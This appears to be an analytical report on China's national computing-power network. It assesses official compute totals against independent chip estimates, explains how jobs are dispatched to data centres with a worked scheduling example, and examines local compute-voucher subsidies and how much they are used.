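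### Gao Wen's three stages

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Gao Wen, whose laboratory hosts the NDRC's platform, described a three-stage plan for the network's future. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) quotes the plan at some length.

1. The first stage is "pooling computing resources nationwide", and about 70 percent of it is complete. Gao explained this as meaning that seven-tenths of China's computing resources are in a single database that updates in real time.
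2. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs among selected participants. At first this will happen within companies or between firms that cooperate, and the public will not have access.
3. In the last stage, jobs will move freely between many providers, and users will not know where their work runs. Gao expects this to take one or two decades.

The "pooling" in the first stage is only monitoring, so completing it would not by itself give anyone access to more accelerators. The 70 percent figure fits the platform's share of the March total but looks slightly out of date, since by July the share was probably closer to 65 percent.

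The other two stages are about dispatch. Gao's remarks do not cover training one model across several data centres, or an authority that could take over an owner's chips, though either could still happen under another programme. Even ordinary dispatch for the general public comes after the second stage, which would last until about 2031, a year after the current five-year plan ends.

MIIT's target of connecting most public computing in a standard way by 2028 sounds much faster than Gao's timetable. The two are compatible if MIIT means common interfaces and identifiers, since providers can agree on those long before they let jobs move between them automatically. Gao's caution is fairly credible because the head of the laboratory that hosts the platform has little reason to make progress sound slow.

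### What the national total amounts to in chips

All these shares depend on the official national total. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI computing, has a nominal speed of about 0.99 PFLOPS at FP16, so one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100s. The table uses this ratio to convert the official totals into H100s.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100s | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
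| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | MIIT's industry conference |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | NDA |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | NDA and MIIT |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | MIIT |

Most of the chips are not H100s. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a system of 384 Ascend chips, has a nominal speed of 300 PFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Matching the June 2026 total would take about 7,300 of these systems, or 2.8 million Ascend chips.

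### Why nominal speed overstates usable speed

A chip reaches its nominal speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy all the time. In practice, they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. If a chip with a nominal speed of 1 PFLOPS spends 60 percent of its time waiting, it delivers 0.4 PFLOPS, but the official total still counts it as 1 PFLOPS. Waiting time usually increases as more chips work on one job, because they have more results to exchange.

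Reporting practices can raise the figure further. Xiamen instructs data centres to enter the highest value when a chip's nominal speed is given as a range, and it doesn't specify the number format for that speed. Many accelerators are twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a careless operator could double a chip's apparent capacity. The agencies have not described their checks, so it is unclear whether such errors reach the national total.

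ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an independent estimate from spring 2026, notes considerable uncertainty about whether Chinese AI chips can perform as their makers promise. It adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips if they broke down.

Nominal speed can understate a chip's value. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export controls. It has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but a fast connection to memory. Inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better at it than the H100. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s by nominal speed. The official total is therefore a poor guide to how many users China's chips could serve, and it is more likely to overstate what they could do in training.

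### The "dark compute" comparison

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the official total of 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the capacity of the Chinese machines in the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. The report, which The Star carried as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), describes a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing.

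Most of that ratio reflects differences in measurement and has little to do with secrecy. The Top500 measures how fast a machine completes a standard test at 64-bit precision, while the Chinese total adds up nominal speeds at 16-bit precision. According to the article, the two are not directly comparable, and the official total would be an estimated 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard.

That is still several hundred times the Chinese capacity in the ranking, which works out at about 0.3 EFLOPS. But owners choose whether to enter the Top500, and Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The ranking is also for supercomputers and leaves out most of the commercial data centres where AI companies keep their chips, so it would be a bad way to estimate any country's AI capacity.

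### Independent estimates

ChinaTalk's estimate is a better test because it counts chips. It puts the computing available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.03 million of these are in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies use remotely and which should not be in a count of domestic capacity. The rest come from three sources:

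- about 460,000 from legal imports
- about 452,000 from smuggled chips
- about 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, with Huawei well ahead of the others

Together these make 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to the 1.9 million implied by the official total for March 2026. ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision and the government at 16-bit, but this makes little difference for most of Nvidia's chips because, like the H100, they are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

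The match is only approximate. The estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 193,500 to 1.35 million. Owners also have a reason not to report smuggled chips. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.36 million, which would make the official total 40 percent too high. But ChinaTalk leaves out older chips and some small manufacturers, which the government may count. The comparison makes it unlikely that the official total is wrong by a factor of five or ten, but an error of a third or more is quite possible.

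A second estimate, by Nick Corvino for ChinaTalk, starts from demand. He worked out how much computing Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors did not share their numbers until both had finished, though Corvino warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His estimate also includes computing abroad, so it is weaker evidence about capacity inside China.

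### The jump in late 2025

The official total's growth is harder to believe than its level. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. The market-research firm IDC had expected 1,037 by year-end, according to Tao. Growth then slowed to about 300 EFLOPS a quarter in the first half of 2026, even though construction was booming.

The increase in those six months equals about 810,000 H100s. Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 had ended in April 2025, so most newly acquired chips must have been Chinese or smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates that about 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in all of 2025. Even if all of those had arrived in the second half of the year, Chinese manufacturers would have had to supply the other 500,000, more than half of ChinaTalk's count of their total supply to date. Owners may also have switched on chips they bought earlier, which would explain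 part of the rise.

A change in counting probably explains some of the rest. Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025) reports that the 788 came from MIIT's conference, while the 1,590 came from the NDA. The official number of data-centre racks also rose 27 percent in the same six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. As monitoring spread, the agencies may have found data centres they had previously missed.

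Past national totals relied partly on estimates. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, which put China's total computing power at 135 EFLOPS several years ago, calculated general-purpose capacity from the number of servers. Today, at least a third of the official AI total is capacity that the NDRC's live platform doesn't cover, so the figures for it must come from other sources. These could include MIIT's provincial data, surveys and estimates.

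MIIT's annual growth figure of 177 percent is measured from the 788 EFLOPS counted in June 2025. If that count missed 300 EFLOPS, for example, real growth was only about 100 percent.

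## How a computing job is matched to a data centre

A firm that needs computing can rent it directly from a cloud company, which CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes as the main route for AI companies. It can also use a provincial or city dispatch platform, which brings together capacity from several owners. On most of these platforms, owners decide what to offer and customers decide what to buy, but a few have software that chooses the data centre.

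Suppose a start-up in Shanghai wants to fine-tune a language model on its customer records. It needs 64 Nvidia chips for ten days, or 15,360 chip-hours, and has 2 terabytes of data.

### Listing capacity

A data centre has to offer its chips before the start-up can find them. Under MIIT's construction plan for its nodes, the provider registers with a service centre, which is the node's public front end, and receives an identifier for its capacity. After the provider files this with the national node, the capacity enters a regional catalogue. The identifier, which CAICT compares to a web address, encodes what the capacity is, where it is and how to reach it. A gateway translates between the provider's own system and the platform's.

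Providers choose whether to join. Shanghai's 2026 call for partners divides applicants into suppliers of computing, users, and companies that help build the platform, and each applicant may join only one group. Suppliers agree to place capacity in the platform's dispatch system and serve users in the city. In return, Shanghai offers introductions to customers, recommendations and, depending on results, possible funding. Experts review every application, and the city can reject a provider.

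A large owner can join in stages, as China Mobile's branch in the western province of Sichuan did. It first assigned identifiers to all its capacity in the province and connected it for monitoring. It then marked the part available for dispatch, and finally began selling through a shared storefront. CAICT puts the connected capacity at more than 540 PFLOPS, about the nominal speed of 545 H100s.

Companies, not regulators, run the nodes. Shanghai's notice on industry nodes requires the builder of a node to have at least 50 million yuan in registered capital and the operator to hold a telecoms licence, unless it is a public institution. MIIT reviews the applications. In a regional node, companies build the marketplace and search systems, while the local communications administration builds the identifier and monitoring systems. The administration's listed duties do not include choosing where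 a job goes.

### From request to contract

The start-up now sends its request to the service centre, which looks up suitable chips in one system and network routes in another. The node plan calls this step "interconnected dispatch", but it describes only the search and does not specify who makes the final choice. In practice the start-up would probably compare the results and pick one, as on any marketplace.

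Customers of Hubei's provincial platform can rent particular servers or submit a whole job and let the platform's software choose a data centre. When they submit a job, they can ask the software to favour low cost, speed, security, short network delay or green electricity. This second option is dispatch in the full sense, but CAICT describes the platform's economic benefits mostly in the future tense and does not say how many jobs it has handled.

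China Mobile's Hubei branch has a separate platform called Lingban. According to Wang and Wu, the company has 27 municipal data centres in the province and 42 computing nodes, some of them still under construction. It also manages idle capacity from other owners together with its own. China Mobile is therefore the dispatcher, the network operator and one of the sellers. This gives it a reason to assign jobs to its own chips first, and the published description of Lingban includes no rule against doing so.

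Lingban sorts its connections by delay: 1 millisecond within a city, 5 across the province, 7 from Wuhan to major cities along the Yangtze and 10 from Wuhan to the eight national hubs. The showcase example is a hospital in Jingzhou, where an AI system gives a preliminary reading of a CT scan in under ten seconds. The 10-millisecond delay to a national hub is only about a thousandth of that time, so upload speed and whether a chip is free matter much more.

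The start-up may sign with an intermediary. MIIT's node plan creates a category of "resale and dispatch" companies, which assign jobs to data centres and guarantee that the work is carried out. Cloud companies, telecom carriers and node operators can qualify by registering. MIIT's interconnection plan promises rules on metering, pricing and trading but sets no tariff, so the buyer and seller agree the price between them. A compute voucher may cover part of the bill.

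A provider can refuse work by staying off the platform or by listing only some of its chips. It is less clear whether it can refuse a job once its chips are listed. Shanghai makes suppliers promise a stable service, but its call neither gives them an explicit right to reject a particular job nor sets a penalty for rejecting one. Under MIIT's plan, common rules will cover connection, dispatch and exit, so a provider should at least be able to leave. In Sichuan, the platform completes an order by calling China Mobile's own management software, which opens and cancels the service, so China Mobile could presumably block an order even if its contract obliged it to accept.

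### Moving the data, running the job and paying

The start-up's 2 terabytes take about 4.4 hours to upload at 1 gigabit per second, or about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Both are short compared with a ten-day job. The customer has to accept that its records will leave its premises, and MIIT's plan makes computing companies and carriers responsible for protecting them.

Long-distance lines may have become much cheaper. Fang Lei, chairman of Jiuzhang Yunji, which runs AI data centres in several provinces, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that a 100-gigabit link between Jinan and Beijing now rents for 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year. Two years earlier, he said, it could cost more than a million. By contrast, Hanso's figure for a private line comes to 1.92 million yuan a year for one gigabit per second.

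The two prices differ more than 600-fold per unit of capacity, so they are almost certainly for different kinds of service. Jinan is also only about 400 km from Beijing. But if a buyer in the west could rent lines at close to Fang's price, moving data would rarely cost as much as the buyer saved on electricity.

The start-up also sends its program, usually in a container, which packages the program with the software libraries it needs. The data centre's own management software then picks the 64 chips and starts the work. The provincial platform doesn't need to control individual chips, and in most cases it probably doesn't.

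The usual billing unit is the card-hour, which is one accelerator used for one hour. The start-up would pay for 15,360 card-hours to whoever holds its contract, which may be a reseller or the data centre. The operating data that MIIT's nodes collect could help settle billing disputes.

A customer who rents a chip by the card-hour pays the same whether the chip is busy or waiting. Jiuzhang Yunji instead charges 18 yuan for a unit it compares to a kilowatt-hour, which is one hour of computing at 312 trillion operations per second. A customer who kept a chip of that speed for 100 hours but used it for only 20 would pay for 20 units, or 360 yuan. The seller bears the cost of the idle time, so it has a strong reason to find other jobs to run on the chip.

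### The scheduling problem

A platform that chooses sites for several jobs at once has to solve an optimisation problem. A simple version minimises the total cost of computing and moving data:

$$\min \sum_j \sum_s x_{js}\,(p_s h_{js} + t_{js})$$

Here $x_{js}$ is 1 if job $j$ goes to site $s$ and 0 if it does not. The price of a chip-hour at the site is $p_s$, the number of chip-hours the job needs there is $h_{js}$, and $t_{js}$ is the cost of transferring its data. Each job must go to exactly one site, and the jobs at a site cannot use more chips than it has free:

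$$\sum_s x_{js} = 1 \ \text{ for every job}, \qquad \sum_j n_j x_{js} \le F_s \ \text{ for every site}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of chips the job needs and $F_s$ the number of free chips. The platform also sets $x_{js}$ to 0 wherever the site has the wrong type of chip, the latency is above the job's limit, or the transfer and the computation together would miss the deadline.

This example uses three invented sites. Wuhan has 150 available Nvidia chips at 10 yuan an hour, Guizhou has 200 at 7 yuan, and Gansu has 500 available Ascend chips at 5 yuan. Three customers in Wuhan submit jobs that have to start at the same time. The table gives the cost of each job at each site, including data transfer.

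| Job | Chips needed | Limits | Wuhan | Guizhou | Gansu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checking camera images from a factory line for 24 hours | 50 | Latency of 5 ms | 12,000 yuan | Too far | Too far |
| B: fine-tuning a model for 100 hours | 100 | Nvidia only; finish within 120 hours | 100,000 yuan | 72,000 yuan | Wrong chip |
| C: analysing a video archive for 40 hours on Nvidia or 60 on Ascend | 150 | Finish within 96 hours | 60,000 yuan | 45,000 yuan | 49,000 yuan |

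Job A has to stay in Wuhan, which leaves 100 free chips there. Jobs B and C are both cheapest to run in Guizhou, but together they need 250 chips and Guizhou has 200. Job C cannot move to Wuhan because it needs 150 chips.

If job C arrives first and is assigned to the cheapest site, it goes to Guizhou. Job B then has to run in Wuhan, and the three jobs cost 157,000 yuan in total. The best solution is to run C in Gansu and B in Guizhou, which brings the total to 133,000 yuan. Job C costs 4,000 yuan more than it would in Guizhou, but job B costs 28,000 yuan less than it would in Wuhan.

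Network speed can also change which job goes where. Suppose job B has 20 terabytes of data. At 10 gigabits per second, the upload to Guizhou takes 4.4 hours and the job finishes in time. At 1 gigabit per second, the upload takes 44 hours and B would miss its deadline, so B must stay in Wuhan and C goes to Guizhou. The total rises to 157,000 yuan again.

A computer solves a case of this size instantly, but real platforms face thousands of jobs that arrive at unpredictable times and often run longer than their owners expected. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that matching work to computing was a very complex optimisation problem, partly because one workflow may need chips at one stage and fast storage at another. He added that distance wastes resources if the chips are in the north and the data is in the south.

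### What research papers optimise

Recent papers solve harder versions of this problem, but often with a different goal. *Optimal Operation Method for Computing Power-Electric Power Coordination* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses a data centre, a network route and a starting time for each job. It minimises the cost of supplying electricity plus a weighted penalty for the time the jobs take.

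In a small test with five jobs and two data centres, one job took a route with more links because the direct one was slow at that hour. By the paper's formula, sending the job's 22 gigabytes over the direct link would have taken about 73 minutes. Sending them over the two faster links that replaced it took about 43 minutes in total.

A larger test used ten data centres and a network based on a European research network. Choosing both where and when each job ran cut electricity costs by 27 percent and raised the use of available wind and solar power from 21 to 97 percent, but the average job took 2.47 hours instead of 1.84.

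In *A Novel Hierarchical Co-Optimization Framework for Coordinated Task Scheduling and Power Dispatch*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a framework that plans power generation a day ahead and then uses a learning algorithm to place jobs in real time. They report that it had 16.2 percent lower carbon emissions and 12.7 percent lower operating costs than the methods they compared it with, and that 98.5 percent of jobs succeeded. Their model accounts for hardware types by assigning a job that needs a GPU an infinite running time on any processor that cannot run it, so the scheduler never sends the job there.

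Both groups tested their methods only in simulation. Liu and colleagues measure jobs in processor cycles, so in their model any data centre can run any job. Luo and colleagues distinguish GPUs from other processors but do not distinguish between different makers' accelerators. Both methods also assume that every data centre obeys the scheduler, even if its owner wants a better price or prefers its own customers. The percentages are best read as an upper limit on what a Chinese platform might achieve with similar jobs and power supplies.

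Schedulers of this kind do work inside single companies. *Task Scheduling in Geo-Distributed Computing*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Tang and colleagues, covers methods for lowering cost, shortening completion times, reducing data transfer, treating users fairly or recovering from faults. It includes MAST, which Meta built for machine-learning jobs in its own data centres. A global queue receives the jobs, and regional schedulers compete for them in a kind of auction. Each bids a score for how well a job would fit, taking into account free chips and the disruption to other work. Because Meta owns all the regions, there is no commercial reason to inflate a score or refuse a job.

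### Why an Nvidia job does not simply run on Ascend chips

In the example, job B could not use Gansu's 500 free chips because its program ran only on Nvidia chips. This is a common problem in China. Xia Lixue, the chief executive of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, told China Securities Journal that the country's computing centres use more than ten kinds of chip, with different software, compilers and communication protocols.

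Developers usually write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them request a matrix multiplication without giving the chip detailed instructions. The framework passes the request to the chip maker's software, CUDA for Nvidia or CANN for Ascend, which translates it into instructions for that maker's chips. An Ascend chip cannot execute instructions for Nvidia chips. A container doesn't solve this problem, because the start-up's container would hold Nvidia's libraries.

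If the program uses only common operations, a developer may be able to move it by changing a few lines and installing Huawei's version of the software. But many fast programs also contain kernels, small routines written for one kind of chip, which engineers have to rewrite. A job that runs on many chips also depends on the chip maker's software for exchanging results between them. After the move, the developer has to check that the model still gives the right answers, because small differences in rounding can add up over a long training run. CAICT describes the cost of rewriting and adapting code as enormous.

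Memory can be an obstacle even when the software works. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64. A job that needs 600 gigabytes fits on eight H100s, which have 640, but not on eight 910Bs, which have 512. To run it on 910Bs, the developer would have to use more chips and divide the model differently.

MIIT proposes a common software layer between programs and chips. Its interconnection plan calls for development frameworks and libraries of ready-made operations for new kinds of chip. CAICT describes a framework called One-GPU that is meant to work with CUDA and OpenCL, an open standard for programming different processors. If such a layer supports an operation on two kinds of chip, a developer can write the code for it once.

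This layer can hide the differences in how customers order chips, submit jobs and pay, and it can select the right version of a program when somebody has prepared several. It cannot give a chip more memory, make it faster or supply an operation that nobody has written for it. A general-purpose layer may also run more slowly than code tuned for one model of chip. The scheduler therefore still needs data on the underlying chips. In the example, job C takes 60 hours on Ascend chips and 40 on Nvidia's.

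Ready-made models avoid most of this difficulty. When customers pay for a model's answers by the token (a short piece of text), the provider adapts the model to its chips once for all of them, and they never deal with the hardware. MIIT's marketplace offers access to more than 300 models. This part of it is probably the closest to supplying computing as a utility, though it helps the start-up with its own training program much less.

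Nvidia has a simpler task with DGX Cloud Lepton, the matching service it launched in May 2025. According to CAICT, the service directs developers to tens of thousands of GPUs at different cloud companies. These are all Nvidia GPUs, so the service can send a job to another company without changing the type of software the job needs.

### How much the platforms are used

MIIT's national platform has grown quickly. The table compares Zhu's figures from August 2025 with those 证券时报 reported from the industry conference in September 2026 (*直击2026中国算力大会*).

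| | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial-level regions connected | 10 | Connection of all 31 in progress |
| Registered company users | Over 1,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Computing providers | Over 100 | Over 200 |
| Products on the marketplace | Not reported | Over 2,000 |

The plan in 2025 was to fully integrate all 31 regions by 2028. The marketplace now also has a section for small and medium-sized companies, which can pay by use or by the token instead of renting whole servers.

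Supply has grown more slowly than the number of users. Two hundred providers is few compared with the 7,000 or more computing centres that MIIT had licensed by June 2025, a figure Reuters attributes to Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one carrier may own dozens of centres. The count of 2,000 products is even harder to interpret. China Mobile's Sichuan storefront alone lists more than 20 specifications, so the products could come from fairly few data centres.

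The 17 regional nodes MIIT has approved are at an early stage too. 第一财经 reported that Guizhou's branch of the national platform went online on 25 June 2026, but the province's interconnection node is a separate project. *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026) explains that the local branches of the three carriers will run the node with the provincial power grid company. In September the province still had to build most of the node's functions, including matching supply and demand.

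On the NDA's side, more than 20 dispatch operators joined the test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory in August 2026, according to the technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The announcement gives the amount of capacity the platform monitors but not how much of it these operators can use.

Two figures roughly indicate how much capacity is open to dispatch. The NDA counted 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. In April 2026 CAICT reported that MIIT's scheme had gathered more than 100 EFLOPS through its identifiers, which would be about 5 percent of the national total if CAICT measured it at FP16. The two figures may include some of the same chips.

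Neither MIIT nor the NDA appears to have published how much work the platforms have dispatched, in jobs, chip-hours or yuan. A figure in chip-hours could be compared with total capacity. If the NDA's 110,000 PFLOPS were all H100s, they would offer about 2.7 million chip-hours a day, so 50,000 dispatched chip-hours a day would be about 2% of capacity and 2 million would be about 74%. Counts of registered users don't measure how much work was dispatched, because a company can register and never rent a chip.

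The local evidence consists of small examples. Just over ten customers, including a logistics company, have ordered online through Sichuan's shared storefront. Shenzhen's city platform brings together more than 130 pools of capacity from across the country, with over 17,000 PFLOPS for AI. A start-up from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used the platform to train a large model on chips in Guizhou. So jobs do cross provincial borders, but CAICT, which reports both cases, doesn't give the size or price of the Guizhou job. CAICT also helps design MIIT's scheme, so it has a reason to choose successful examples.

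For comparison, CAICT estimates that China's market for AI computing services was worth more than 130 billion yuan in 2025. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the cloud businesses of China Telecom and China Mobile had the largest shares. Most of that trade probably never passed through a government platform.

### One national cloud or many buyers

Chen Yili described a far more centralised system at a conference in June 2025. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud", he said, and the cloud would organise and schedule the work. Users would state how much computing and network capacity they needed, without having to worry about the chips. Reuters noted that some analysts doubted the plan because of technical difficulties, including the mix of Nvidia and Ascend chips.

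Fang Lei took the opposite view in an interview with China Securities Journal, saying that users should combine capacity from different companies themselves, since they care most about cost. A model developer might buy some computing from Jiuzhang Yunji and some from a competitor, connect the two over a fast private line, and write its own software to divide the work. The state would provide the lines, and competition between sellers would bring down prices. Whether the two sites could share a single training run is a separate technical question.

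Both men have an interest in the outcome. Chen's institute designs the public scheme, and Fang's company sells computing and would lose some control over its customers if a state cloud stood between them.

In the example with three jobs, the central scheduler saved 24,000 yuan by considering all the jobs together and sending C to its second-cheapest site. But a market could produce the same assignment if Guizhou raised its price when demand was high. At any Guizhou price between about 7.7 and 9.8 yuan per chip-hour, C's owner would choose Gansu, while B's owner would still prefer Guizhou to Wuhan. A national cloud would not need to assign their jobs, although B's owner would pay more than under the central plan and the Guizhou data centre would keep the difference.

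Prices work this way only if they change quickly and customers can compare them. Many small firms also have no engineers to write the software Fang describes, so they need an intermediary, and a good public marketplace would help them find one. The rules MIIT has issued so far mostly fit this middle course. They provide for common identifiers, many sellers and competing resale companies, without requiring owners to hand their chips to a single cloud.

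## How compute vouchers work and whom they serve

A compute voucher is a local-government subsidy that pays part of a firm's bill for rented computing. With most vouchers, the firm pays the data centre in full and claims a share back later. Provinces, cities and districts set their own budgets and rules, so two firms that rent the same chips at the same price can receive very different amounts.

### From purchase to refund

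The south-eastern province of Jiangxi has published detailed rules, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), which took effect on 6 August 2026. Firms, universities and research institutes in the province can apply if they have no ties to the supplier and have stayed off the government's list of seriously untrustworthy organisations for three years. The supplier must have AI or supercomputing equipment, above a minimum size in the case of AI, and be able to provide local service. A claim goes through five steps:

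1. The customer and the supplier register on the province's dispatch platform, and the customer uploads the contract.
2. The customer uses the computing and pays the bill.
3. The customer applies for the refund, with payment records and proof of use.
4. The provincial big-data centre checks the documents and can ask the supplier to confirm the sale. The provincial development and reform commission and other departments then review the claim.
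5. The province publishes the results, hears any objections and pays.

The refund is capped at 20 percent of the bill and 1 million yuan per customer per year, and customers who qualify for less than 10,000 yuan receive nothing. If the start-up that needed 15,360 card-hours were in Jiangxi and paid a hypothetical 10 yuan for each, its bill would be 153,600 yuan and its refund at most 30,720 yuan. The province lowers the percentage if approved claims exceed the year's budget, so the start-up would not know its refund when it signed the contract.

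Beijing's new "computing innovation voucher" works more like an ordinary voucher. A small technology firm collects it online before buying, and the supplier later redeems it with the city. Beijing Youth Daily reported in September 2026 that the voucher covers up to 25 percent of a contract. The yearly limit is 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 for firms in recognised incubators.

### Local schemes compared

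Shanghai has one of the largest budgets, with vouchers worth 600 million yuan that cover up to 30 percent of the rent for AI computing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The city's application notice for 2026 opens them to organisations in Shanghai that develop or apply large models and AI agents. Hunan's rules are more generous to large customers than Jiangxi's, according to 湖南省政府门户网站's *每年最高能领1000万元！湖南算力券这样领* (2026). Hohhot's voucher is for firms, universities and research institutes that buy computing power through the Horinger cluster area's dispatch platform, according to China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025).

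| | Budget | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per customer | Eligible suppliers | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan | Up to 30% | Not stated | Any unrelated supplier in good standing | After use; four rounds in 2026 |
| Hohhot | 50 million yuan a year | Not stated | Not stated | Sellers on the Horinger platform | Not stated |
| Hunan | 100 million yuan a year | Up to 30% | 10 million yuan | Certified suppliers connected to the provincial platform | After use; one round a year |
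| Jiangxi | Set each year | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | Suppliers that meet the rules above | After use; normally one round a year |

Some vouchers cover a much higher share of rental fees. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* puts the maximum at 80 percent, but Shanghai's July 2025 measures allow up to 100 percent for one year when the city and a district pay together. The Shanghai offer favours young and small firms.

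The size of the caps shows that vouchers are also for larger firms. In Hunan, ten companies at the 10-million-yuan cap would use up the annual budget. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, offers 100 million yuan a year with a cap of 20 million per company, so five companies could use up its budget.

Beijing's citywide scheme has changed whom it targets more than once. Under the 2024 rules, the city paid up to 20 percent of a contract, capped at 2 million yuan a year. In 2025 it required projects to spend at least 80 million yuan on computing, or 20 million if they were developing general-purpose agents. These minimums excluded almost every small company. The 2026 rules have four tracks. Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics and AI for science can receive up to 50 percent of their costs, capped at 30 million yuan. Developers of newly registered models can receive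 up to 10 percent, capped at 300,000 yuan.

### The 2026 programme for small firms

In April 2026, MIIT launched a national programme to make computing cheaper and easier to use for small and medium-sized firms. By the end of 2028, it should reach at least 10 of the 15 industry categories the government uses to classify such firms, according to 中国电子报's *普惠算力赋能中小企业发展专项行动启动* (2026).

*China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that small-business service platforms will distribute the programme's vouchers and that MIIT wants local authorities to simplify applications. The published summaries mention no central budget for the vouchers, so local governments will probably continue to pay most of the cost.

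MIIT also wants sellers to charge by use, and it encourages experiments with "computing power supermarkets" and "computing power banks". A supermarket is an online marketplace. In a bank, a company deposits idle capacity and withdraws it later. Nobody can store an unused chip-hour, so a company that deposits ten idle chips in March and makes a withdrawal in June would be lending out its chips in return for the use of other chips later, which works only if somebody has spare chips in June.

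GMT8 Press' *Encouraging the establishment of dedicated computing power pools* (2026) describes "pools" that several suppliers would join through standard interfaces to provide capacity to small firms. The programme would also gather idle local capacity on MIIT's China Computing Power Platform. This is pooling in the cloud-computing sense, and most small firms' jobs would fit in one data centre anyway. But MIIT is also encouraging carriers and computing companies to build small data centres near groups of small firms. These would give the firms faster service but add capacity that competes with the idle centres.

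### How much of Hohhot's capacity the vouchers could fill

Hohhot's budget allows a rough estimate of how much computing a voucher scheme can support. The city has announced 50 million yuan a year but not the share of the bill it pays. The estimate assumes a share of 30 percent, the maximum in Shanghai and Hunan, and Jiuzhang Yunji's price of 18 yuan for an hour at 312 TFLOPS, as reported by China Securities Journal.

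$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000\ \text{yuan}}{0.30 \times 18\ \text{yuan per chip-hour}} \approx 9.3\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

The vouchers would support about 1,060 chips running all year (8,760 hours each). 廉 puts Hohhot's capacity at 125,000 PFLOPS, which equals about 400,000 chips of this speed, so the scheme covers about 0.3 percent of the city's capacity. If Hohhot reaches its goal of 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026, the share falls below 0.1 percent.

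The result depends on the assumed subsidy rate and price. Xiamen's 2024 notice sets the same yearly budget of 50 million yuan but a subsidy of up to 50 percent. At 50 percent, Hohhot's budget would support only about 630 chips. A lower rate would support more chips because customers would pay more of the bill. The 18-yuan hourly price is a retail price for small users, and a company that rents many chips for months would expect to pay less. But even at 6 yuan an hour and a 10 percent subsidy, the vouchers would cover only about 2.4 percent of Hohhot's capacity.

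Vouchers matter more in cities with many users and fewer chips. Wuhan planned to issue 100 million yuan of them in 2026 and expected to have 15,000 PFLOPS of usable capacity by year-end, according to 东方财富网's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券” 让算力像水电一样用得起* (2026). Under the assumptions used for Hohhot, that budget would cover about 4.4 percent of the capacity.

Voucher budgets are also small nationally. Hangzhou raised its budget to 250 million yuan a year in 2024. Together with the budgets of Shanghai, Hunan, Wuhan, Beijing E-Town, Hohhot and Xiamen, that comes to 1.25 billion yuan, or about 1 percent of the 130 billion yuan that CAICT estimates customers spent on AI computing services in 2025. The true share is higher because many other cities have schemes, but it would take several times as many vouchers to affect demand much.

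### Take-up and added demand

These figures are budgets, and a city may pay out less than it has set aside. None of these governments appears to have published how much it has paid or to how many firms, so the evidence on take-up is mostly individual cases.

Hangzhou Daily described two compute voucher schemes in October 2026. In one, the city's Binjiang district pays 60 percent of start-ups' costs in a special section of Alibaba's cloud. The district's share is automatically credited to each start-up's cloud account.

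One recipient, Shenru Yunjing, sells software that drafts bids for contracts and already had positive cash flow. It was spending tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing and received its first credit, of more than 20,000 yuan, in October. The founder, Chen Yufeng, plans to spend the savings on improving the product. Some of that may pay for more computing, but the district has also subsidised purchases the firm was already making.

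The other firm, Qiwan Zhichuang, generates video with AI, and computing makes up almost 90 percent of its operating costs. Its co-founder, Pan Yuanbin, said the subsidy made it much cheaper to try things that might fail, which probably increases the firm's use of computing. But the company moved to Binjiang from Shanghai in August, after comparing several cities, so its existing demand added nothing to the national total.

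Many schemes also pay for past purchases. 邵 (2026) reports in *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现* that Jiangxi's second round of 2026 was open for applications in November and accepted spending on computing and tokens back to 1 January. Firms that bought computing between January and July did so before the current rules took effect, so the refund cannot have caused those purchases unless the firms already expected a subsidy. Hunan's scheme likewise covers purchases since October 2025, although its platform was due to start trial operation only at the end of June 2026.

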